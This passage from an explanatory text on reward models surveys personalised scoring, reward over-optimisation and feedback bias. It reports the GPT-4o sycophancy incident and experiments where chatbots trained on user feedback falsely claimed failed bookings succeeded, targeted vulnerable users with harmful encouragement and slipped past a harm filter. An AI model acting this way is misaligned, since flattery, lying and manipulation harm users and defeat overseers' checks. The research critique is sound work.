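A trained scorer makes most sense when a developer has labels that a general model couldn't guess from instructions. The votes in *LitBench* reflect the taste of one online community, and reward models trained on 43,827 pairs beat the best judge by five points. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs by length and kept only those in which the more popular story was posted later, so it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes. A small model trained on much larger sets without one or both of these corrections levelled off at 65% to 70%.

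Fewer labels can be enough for a narrow criterion. Rashkin's annotators spent a median of 82 seconds on each text, so three ratings of 1,920 texts took roughly 130 hours. At the $15 an hour that Stahl's team paid its readers, that would cost about $2,000, not counting the cost of training the annotators and checking their work. These ratings were enough to train a good specificity scorer but a fairly weak priority scorer. Asking annotators a better question about priority might have improved that scorer more than collecting additional ratings.

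Labels for the wrong objective can make a trained scorer worse than a prompted judge. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score empathetic replies against rubrics for understanding the user's feelings, expressing that understanding and making the user feel supported. Training a 7-billion-parameter generator on these scores raised its result on a test of emotional intelligence from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. The same generator reached 62.3 when trained with a general-purpose reward model and 59.7 with an older method that used small trained scorers for empathy.

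A language model judged that test, and it may favour a generator trained by another language model. But people also preferred replies from the generator trained on the rubrics to replies from the one trained on the general reward model, in 72% of comparisons of overall emotional intelligence on the test's scenarios. On simpler conversations the figure was 61%, and for empathy alone it was 50%. Wang and colleagues didn't fit a new scorer to human ratings on their own rubrics, so their results don't show that prompting works better than fitting a scorer.

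The small scorer is cheaper when training needs many scores. For each story, Stahl's three scorers produced 24 scores for eight feedback texts. If the panel of three judges had compared every pair in both orders, it would have needed 168 verdicts from much larger models. A judge that scores texts one at a time, as in *PERM*, would cost far less. For a few hundred checks before a release, the cost of a prompted judge hardly matters, and collecting labels to train a scorer would probably cost more.

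A fixed scorer always gives the same text the same score, while a company that provides a judge online may change or withdraw it. A prompted judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the texts, so Stahl and colleagues counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order was swapped. But a fixed scorer also keeps its mistakes, and a generator has thousands of chances to produce text that exploits them. A developer can avoid unexpected updates by running an open model as a judge, but that judge would have the same weakness.

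If the objective is likely to change, a prompted judge is easier to adapt, because a trained scorer would need new ratings. Training a separate scorer for each criterion makes some changes easier, though. Stahl and colleagues could drop priority and specificity from the reward without collecting new labels, and that version produced the feedback readers liked best.

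## Responses scored for individual users

Stahl's scorers learned from average ratings, which hide disagreements between raters. These are often just differences in taste. Suppose Ana and Ben ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a shirt. One reply lists three steps. The other gives the same steps after some sympathy and an explanation of why salt works. Ana prefers the short reply and Ben prefers the long one.

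A reward model that reads only the question and the reply cannot correctly predict both Ana's preference for the short reply and Ben's preference for the long one. If it scores the short reply higher by $d$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana's choice a probability of $\sigma(d)$ and Ben's a probability of $1-\sigma(d)$. The average loss over the two choices is lowest at $d=0$, where both replies get the same score. If 70 out of 100 users agree with Ana, the loss is lowest at $d=\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Best-of-n sampling would then send the short reply to all 100 users, including the 30 who prefer the long one.

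Training a separate reward model for each user is rarely practical, because few people will compare hundreds of replies. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a model trained only on one user's comparisons needed more than 500 of them to reach full accuracy. Researchers therefore share most of the reward model between users and give it a little information about each one.

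### Base scores and personal weights

Reward factorisation gives each response several base scores and each user a weight for each base score. User $i$'s score for response $y$ in context $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the $j$-th base score, which is the same for everyone, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the user's weight for it. Suppose there are two base scores, for brevity and warmth. Ana's weights are 1.0 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

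| | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Long reply | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The model now predicts that Ana will choose the short reply with probability 0.77 and that Ben will choose the long one with probability 0.71. The film recommender used the same kind of sum to predict ratings, but here a network computes the base scores from the text, so the model can score a reply that nobody has rated.

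Shenfeld and colleagues derive the base scores from users' preferences instead of choosing them in advance. They start with a preference matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if not. In one experiment, a language model simulated 84 users with different tastes, such as a preference for formal and concise answers, and judged the same 100 pairs as each user.

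A singular value decomposition then approximates the matrix by the product of two narrower ones. With eight base scores, one narrow matrix has eight weights for each user. The other has eight numbers for each pair of responses, which represent the differences between the two responses' base scores. For the full matrix, 1,472 numbers approximate 8,400 choices, so they mostly capture patterns that many users share.

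These numbers cover only the pairs in the matrix, so the team trained a small language model to predict them from the text. They then adjusted this model and the users' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded choices. Doubling every weight and halving every base score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a penalty on large weights is used to fix the scale. Without the penalty, or with random starting values instead of the decomposition, results varied more between training runs.

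The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few data sets have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, does not. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to make about 110,000 choices for those people, based on their self-descriptions. Base scores learned this way reflect how a language model predicted people would differ.

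### Learning a new user's weights

For a new user, the base scores stay fixed and only the weights are unknown, so logistic regression can estimate them from a few choices. The method also picks the questions. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between two responses' base scores, it looks for the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\mathbf{d}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{d}},\qquad H=\beta I+\sum_{s}p_s(1-p_s)\,\mathbf{d}_s\mathbf{d}_s^{\top}.$$

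The sum runs over the questions already asked, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H$ is large in the directions that earlier questions have tested, so the rule favours pairs whose responses differ in other directions.

One of the two replies about the wine stain scores 1.5 higher than the other on brevity and 1.5 lower on warmth. A new user's choice between the replies suggests which quality matters more to that user, but not whether they care much about either. The next question should compare a reply that is both short and warm with one that is neither. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

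The team then tested the method on 28 volunteers (a chart in the appendix shows 25). Each made 15 choices to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version selected for them. They preferred the selected version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if every comparison were independent, so it probably allows for differences between people. Some volunteers almost always preferred the selected version, while others had little preference.

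The volunteers judged for themselves, so this is better evidence than most in the field, but it doesn't show how much the personal weights contributed. GPT-4o revised its own answer many times, each time with a random pair of traits, and the reward model selected one of the revisions. Revising may improve an answer for everyone, and most people may like a trait such as "engaging". Comparing against a revision selected using the average user's weights would be fairer.

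Shenfeld and colleagues compared the method with a shared reward model on simulated users. Personal weights raised the win rate by about 10% on PRISM and by more than 25% for the users with built-in tastes. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, who are most likely less varied than the public.

### A written profile as input

A reward model can instead take a description of the user as input, along with the question and the response. Users can check and correct this description. To train the model, though, developers need labels indicating which response suits the person described.

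In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invented 1,700 users, starting from 20 real profiles, and had GPT-4o-mini answer questions with and without a user's profile. As a shortcut, they assumed that the response written with the profile was the better one in each of 10,000 pairs, and fitted Bradley-Terry models to those pairs. Jeong and colleagues had made nearly the same assumption for the personalisation score in their film recommender.

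As with the film pitches, a reward model could learn to predict these labels just by detecting signs of personalisation, such as any mention of a job, without using the profile.

Results on Tao and colleagues' benchmark suggest that much of the learning was of this kind. Each easy pair contains the response that human evaluators selected and one that is more general or fits the user badly, while the medium and hard pairs contain rewritten answers that differ only slightly. The table gives accuracy on questions written for a particular user, first for a model trained on 3,632 general pairs and then for one also trained on the 10,000 profile pairs.

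| Base model | Easy: without / with profile pairs | Medium: without / with | Hard: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 33.6% / 85.9% | 61.6% / 68.3% | 54.7% / 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 59.6% / 88.7% | 64.3% / 71.2% | 62.7% / 64.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 71.7% / 88.5% | 64.2% / 71.5% | 57.3% / 61.0% |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 52 points on the easy pairs, which resemble the training data, but by only two to four points on the hard ones. The gain of about seven points on medium pairs suggests that the labels also taught something subtler. Length may explain part of the gain on easy pairs. Another reward model's wordiness score alone identified the preferred response in 84% of the easy pairs and 61% of the hard ones.

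The shortcut could also lead a generator to personalise too much. In one example, a user asks for an adventure film with inventive action scenes, and the response that evaluators rejected mentions the user's bike, game sketches and physics notebook while recommending the film. A reward model trained to prefer any response that uses the profile might well score it highly. The shortcut would be removed if the rejected response were one written for a different user, because both responses would then contain personal details.

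### Writing criteria before the score

A fixed profile or set of weights doesn't account for how a user's tastes change with the situation. For example, the same person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from Alibaba that writes a new assessment for each request. The model reads some of the user's earlier choices and any stated preferences. It then writes a short persona, lists weighted criteria for the request and scores the responses against them.

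Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate assessments written by OpenAI's o3. In the second stage, it has to infer the user's preferences from past choices, and reinforcement learning rewards it with

$$R=0.5\,c+v.$$

Here $c$ is a prompted judge's grade, from 0 to 1, for how well the assessment covers preferences that the user stated or that a language model supplied. The value of $v$ is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An assessment with a coverage grade of 0.8 earns 1.4 with the right verdict and 0.4 with the wrong one. The third stage drops the coverage grade and adds more difficult pairs. The *EnGRICH* method for critiques, by contrast, gives no credit for reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict.

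After training, the model can write several assessments of the same response and average the scores. It can also score the response as if for other users with similar personas, then add the average of those scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested these options on choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. All four rows use Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

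| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| One Bradley-Terry model for all users | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 assessments plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

With one assessment, P-GenRM was 5.5 points more accurate than the shared model on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 points more accurate on PRISM. These gaps are roughly two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but modest. Part of it may come from writing out the reasoning rather than from using information about the user.

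Using scores for similar users improved accuracy little. When P-GenRM wrote 32 assessments for the user alone, its accuracy was 75.6% and 67.7% on the two data sets, within half a percentage point of the best results. When it used only the scores for similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the shared model on both data sets. Including similar users may still save computing time, since the best setting used 24 assessments instead of 32.

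The comparison also shows that results on simulated users can be misleading. Variational preference learning, an older method that summarises a user's choices as a vector, had win rates of 78% to 80% on Shenfeld's simulated users. But on these records of people's choices, it was less accurate than the shared model, by nine points on Chatbot Arena and five points on PRISM.

### A benchmark built from personal criteria

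In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal fit from general quality. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with criteria based on what that user had said they needed. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them. Five annotators rated how well the responses met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5. Responses written to meet them averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the others averaged about 1.5.

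Gemini-3-Flash, used as a prompted judge, had the highest accuracy, at 72% to 76% across three subject areas. This result is hard to interpret as a measure of personalisation because the main test gave the models no information about the user. They could pick the better response only when the personal criteria overlapped with general quality or when the responses differed in some other way. Responses that met the criteria also had slightly higher general quality ratings, with average helpfulness of about 4.9, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for those that avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it was judging its own writing.

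When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's true criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. Adding a list of the user's past posts to a general reward model's input lowered its accuracy. When a second model first turned the posts into likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. This supports P-GenRM's approach of writing criteria before scoring.

Ma and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be for selecting responses or training a language model. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses each selected from 16 candidates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, and a correlation at least that high would occur about one time in three if the rankings were unrelated. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second at selecting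 responses.

### What strangers can judge

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of personalised responses. Llama-3.3-70B used chat logs from WildChat to list facts and preferences for each user. Five language models then wrote responses based on the entries that annotators considered relevant to a new request. Three paid annotators compared each personalised response with a generic one and rated their preference from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral.

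The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, close to the best of the prompted judges, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest correlation, although it also gave the highest average rating, 4.0 compared with the annotators' 3.2.

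Disagreement between annotators explains only part of this. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with each other. If each target was the average of three ratings, a fourth annotator would be expected to reach about 0.44, somewhat better than the reward models did, and a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared opinion would reach nearly 0.8. Another likely reason is the small amount of data, since the 1,101 ratings covered only 80 combinations of a request and two responses.

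Some prompted judges also gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned the user's details, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead scored such responses 0.39 points lower. Across the five models, those that mentioned personal details more often in their own responses also scored such mentions higher. A developer who uses one model both to write and to judge responses would reinforce that model's tendency to mention or omit them.

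Like the raters of the film pitches, the annotators may be the wrong people to judge the responses. They saw only a list of inferences about a stranger, and many such inferences are wrong. In an earlier part of the study, Llama had inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Even an accurate list leaves a lot out. A stranger who reads that a user writes Java for a living may think a coding joke suits the user's birthday poem, while the user may be tired of coding jokes. Averaging the ratings of three strangers also removes some of the individual variation that personalisation is meant to serve. Zhang, Liu and August say that the user should ideally be the judge.

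*PersonaFeedback* has the same weakness, because its nine evaluators had to imagine what an invented person would want. Tao and colleagues also dropped the pairs on which the evaluators agreed least, which may be the ones only the user could judge. The annotators for *Personalized RewardBench* had an easier task, since they only checked responses against written criteria, but they couldn't tell whether meeting those criteria would have pleased the user.

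Users are the best judges of tone, length and emphasis. They are less reliable on accuracy, as the heart reactions showed.

### Few labels, changing tastes and agreement

When a user has given little feedback, every method relies on assumptions about their preferences. In reward factorisation, the penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, so the model gives every response the same score before the user has made any choices. Pulling the weights towards the average user's would be a better starting point, because the model would then act as a general reward model until the new user's choices changed the weights.

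Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM on users with short histories, and it agreed with a reference ranking slightly better than a much larger prompted model did (0.638 compared with 0.619). But language models had produced the reference ranking. The published figures are also consistent with ranking six items in each of three subject areas, in which case the whole difference would equal the effect of swapping two adjacent items in one ranking. Accuracy also varied between groups of similar users in PRISM, from 58% to 75%, so the model can serve some users badly even when its average accuracy is good.

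A user's old choices can become misleading as their tastes change. Suppose a user preferred the shorter response for each of their first 15 questions, then starts a course and wants fuller explanations. If each question tests brevity equally and all answers count equally, the estimated weight for brevity reaches zero only after the user has chosen the longer response 15 times. Counting recent answers more heavily would correct the estimate sooner but leave less data for it. P-GenRM adapts to the current request, but it picks past choices at random, so an old choice is as likely to influence the result as a recent one. Zhang, Liu and August studied only stable traits and left outdated ones to later research.

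A personal score may also reward agreement with the user, a form of sycophancy. Suppose one base score is high for responses that favour raising taxes and low for those that oppose it. If half the users have a weight of 1 and the other half −1, a shared model gives the base score a weight of about zero because they cancel out. With personal weights, each side gets responses that support its existing view. This is a prediction from how the method works, not a measured result, but it is plausible because Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately selected controversial questions for PRISM, where users' choices may well depend on their opinions.

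As a precaution, a developer could personalise only style and use a shared score for accuracy and balance. This is harder with learned base scores because they have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the main differences their scores captured, and it gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". A developer would need to inspect each base score in this way and decide whether users should be able to change its weight.

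## Why scores come apart from what users want

Suppose someone writes an angry resignation letter at midnight and asks a chatbot whether to send it. The chatbot calls the letter brave, and a reward model trained on thumbs-up reactions gives this reply a high score. The score could mislead in three ways:

- Users may rarely give such replies a thumbs-up, in which case the reward model predicted the label wrongly. This is a prediction gap.
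- The thumbs-up may come from a few delighted users, while most people disliked the reply and pressed nothing. This is a reporting gap, because the label misrepresents what users thought.
- Most users may have liked the reply at midnight and regretted following it in the morning. This is a reflection gap, between what people choose in the moment and what they would endorse with more time or information.

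If all the quantities are on one scale, the gaps add up. With $r$ for the score, $\ell$ for the average label, $j$ for users' average judgement at the time and $e$ for the judgement they would endorse on reflection,

$$r-e=(r-\ell)+(\ell-j)+(j-e).$$

More labels of the same kind bring $r$ closer to $\ell$ but don't shrink the other two terms, which would be just as large even if the reward model predicted every label perfectly.

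### How selection favours errors

Prediction errors matter more once a system selects responses by their scores. Suppose a response's score is $S=Q+Z$, where $Q$ is the response's quality and $Z$ is the error in the score. $Q$ and $Z$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The system generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

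The highest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the best score averages about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that is quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Both variances are 1, so half the score, about 1.25, comes from quality and the other half from luck. The score is therefore twice the real gain, but the selected response is still much better than an average one, and choosing from more responses would improve it further.

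Quality falls only with other kinds of error. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model mistakenly rewards, such as empty flattery. These flawed responses have a quality of −2 but a score of 8, and the rest behave as before.

| Responses to choose from | Ordinary errors only: score / quality | With the rare flaw: score / quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 / 1.25 | 2.59 / 1.20 |
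| 100 | 3.55 / 1.77 | 3.97 / 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 / 2.29 | 6.74 / −0.42 |

The flaw appears in fewer than 2% of sets of 16 responses, where it hardly matters, but in 63% of sets of 1,000. Whenever it appears, the flawed response gets the highest score. The average score of the selected responses therefore keeps rising while their quality drops below that of an unselected response. A flaw this rare would barely affect held-out accuracy, so the usual check would miss it.

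Quality can also fall when a pattern in the training data stops holding. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn to prefer length without limit, and the generator may then write answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the declines in their experiments. The unwanted goodbyes from Meta's assistant are a similar case, and version 12 of Meta's characters may be another.

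### Measuring over-optimisation

Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of responses. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

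The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000, which makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after seeing all the data.

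Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't. Much like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the generator moved but didn't improve quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

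Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's judgements and found that the curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

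A newer study measures how much additional labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses. With $M$ for the number of comparisons and $K$ for the KL divergence, their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

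$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

This is very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and another tenfold increase would add about 9%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the actual percentages differ. For the smallest reward model, the data are consistent with both this curve and growth proportional to $\log M$, but either implies sharply diminishing returns.

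Under this theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify an increase of at most about 2.3 nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling adds that much when $n$ rises about tenfold. A team with few labels should therefore choose from fewer responses or stop training sooner.

In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. The gain still grew in much the same way, although the curve fitted less closely. Random mistakes partly cancel out, as with the labels for character chat. Mistakes that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, and none of these studies could detect them because each treats another model's output as the truth. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

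### Who chooses to react

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose 1,000 people see a chatbot's agreeable reply to a question and 1,000 see a more candid one. Suppose also that people who enjoy being agreed with often press thumbs-up, people who dislike candour often press thumbs-down, and everyone else seldom reacts.

| | Agreeable reply | Candid reply |
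|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 20 (4% of the satisfied) | 7 (1% of the satisfied) |
| Thumbs-down | 5 (1% of the dissatisfied) | 12 (4% of the dissatisfied) |
| Positive share of reactions | 80% | 37% |

More people were satisfied with the candid reply, but a reward model trained on the reactions would score the agreeable reply far higher. Showing each reply to a million people would not change the percentages.

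In principle, a company can estimate how many users were satisfied by dividing the number of thumbs-up by the share of satisfied users who press the button. If 4% press it, 20 thumbs-up mean 500 satisfied users. But the company has to know that percentage for each kind of reply, and it can't work it out from the reactions alone, since the same 20 thumbs-up could come from 2,000 satisfied users, 1% of whom pressed the button. It would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who pressed nothing, whether they were satisfied.

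The problem is worst when reactions are rare, as hearts are for Meta's assistant, because a small change in who reacts can then outweigh a real change in quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user reactions probably helped make ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the chatbot's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

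OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user reactions probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

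OpenAI's standard tests before release mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to release the model.

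By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, choices between two replies and patterns of use. A model trained partly on thumbs-up reactions should do well on such a test, whether or not it gives better advice. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on the reactions that the company had just started to optimise for.

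It is unclear how much the new thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only that reward. Its accounts also don't show whether most users enjoyed the flattery or the reactions misrepresented their views. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests that users enjoyed the flattery only for a while. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

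### When people choose what they later regret

People often do things they wish they did less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. They use a mathematical model to show how a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can make the same mistake.

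In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, in which case the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Its interest in the session survives each item with probability $q$. While the interest lasts, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Viewing each item also means giving up $W$, the value of what the user could have done instead.

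The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The impulsive self then adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ more, which cost time and bring no benefit. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $U$ are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad U=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $U$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Suppose $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$, and the platform tries two changes.

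| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the session length, but one doubles the benefit and the other removes it. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish between them. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

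Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement works well if no item is very hard to stop viewing and all items have about the same value. It causes problems when the most engaging content has a stronger pull on the impulsive self, or when that content holds the reflective self for longer but gives less value per item. A chatbot that stretches a short answer over six messages would be an example of the second problem.

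The model is about feeds of posts and videos, and the paper doesn't test it on data. It also assumes that people know how much they benefit from a visit, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use increases the desire for more. But it could explain why the reward model that most lengthened Chai's conversations improved retention the least, since some of the extra messages may have come from users who would rather have stopped.

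### Training on feedback that users can be led to give

A generator can also learn to bring about the choices that earn it approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and the researchers trained it on those users' positive and negative reactions without a separate reward model.

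In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and reacted well to encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. Larger Google Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same problem.

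In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible. More data on how each user reacts could therefore increase the harm, because it could help a chatbot target such people more accurately.

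Averages can easily hide harm to 2% of users. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with such users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, including when 2% of users were harmed.

The main weakness of these experiments is that language models supplied the users' reactions. In one setting, simulated users who took harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The study shows what training can do if some users react in these ways, but not how many real people do. The booking result needs fewer assumptions, because users can't penalise a lie until they discover it.

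### Wellbeing and the charge of paternalism

The live chatbot tests at Chai, Meta and Ash measured conversation length, reactions and return visits, which don't show whether people were better off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This is good evidence that people can use a product heavily and benefit little from it. It may not apply to chatbots, though, because a conversation may solve a problem or comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, rather than just fill spare time as a feed does.

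A critic could reply that overriding users' choices is paternalistic. An adult who spends an evening with a fictional character may have good reasons, and a company has no special insight into how that person should live. The view someone expresses the next morning may not be right either, since it may reflect guilt or a wish to seem disciplined. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but they don't try to prove it.

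This objection is strong when people know what they are choosing and the choice mainly affects them, but much weaker when the chatbot has misled them. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist hasn't chosen to miss the trip, so correcting the reward respects their wishes. The objection also doesn't account for the fact that a company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations is already influencing what people do.

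Companies can answer much of the objection by letting users decide. Some platforms let people set reminders to take a break. In Kleinberg's model, these reminders help most when the content is hard to stop viewing and have little effect when it isn't. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. These controls work only if people know about them and understand what they change.

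### Several reward models and fresh labels

Combining several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four scores with independent errors would raise the quality of the selected response from 1.25 to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for perfect scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, quality would reach only 1.30. Reward models trained on the same labels may well be closer to the correlated case. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which such ensembles helped, but according to the title of one, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

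Fresh labels let the reward model learn from the responses that the generator now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing one long training run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, final quality rises by

$$\beta d\log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original generator was the most reliable method, although it limited how much the generator could improve.

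New labels would help a developer like Meta, whose reward models for character chat went out of date within weeks, but not when the feedback itself is the problem. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot became more manipulative even though it received new reactions in every round.

### Constraints in place of weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a large gain on one score can make up for a loss on another. A constraint rules this out by setting a minimum, as in Han and colleagues' untested proposal for the heart score.

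Williams and colleagues tested a form of constraint in which another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught many of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter.

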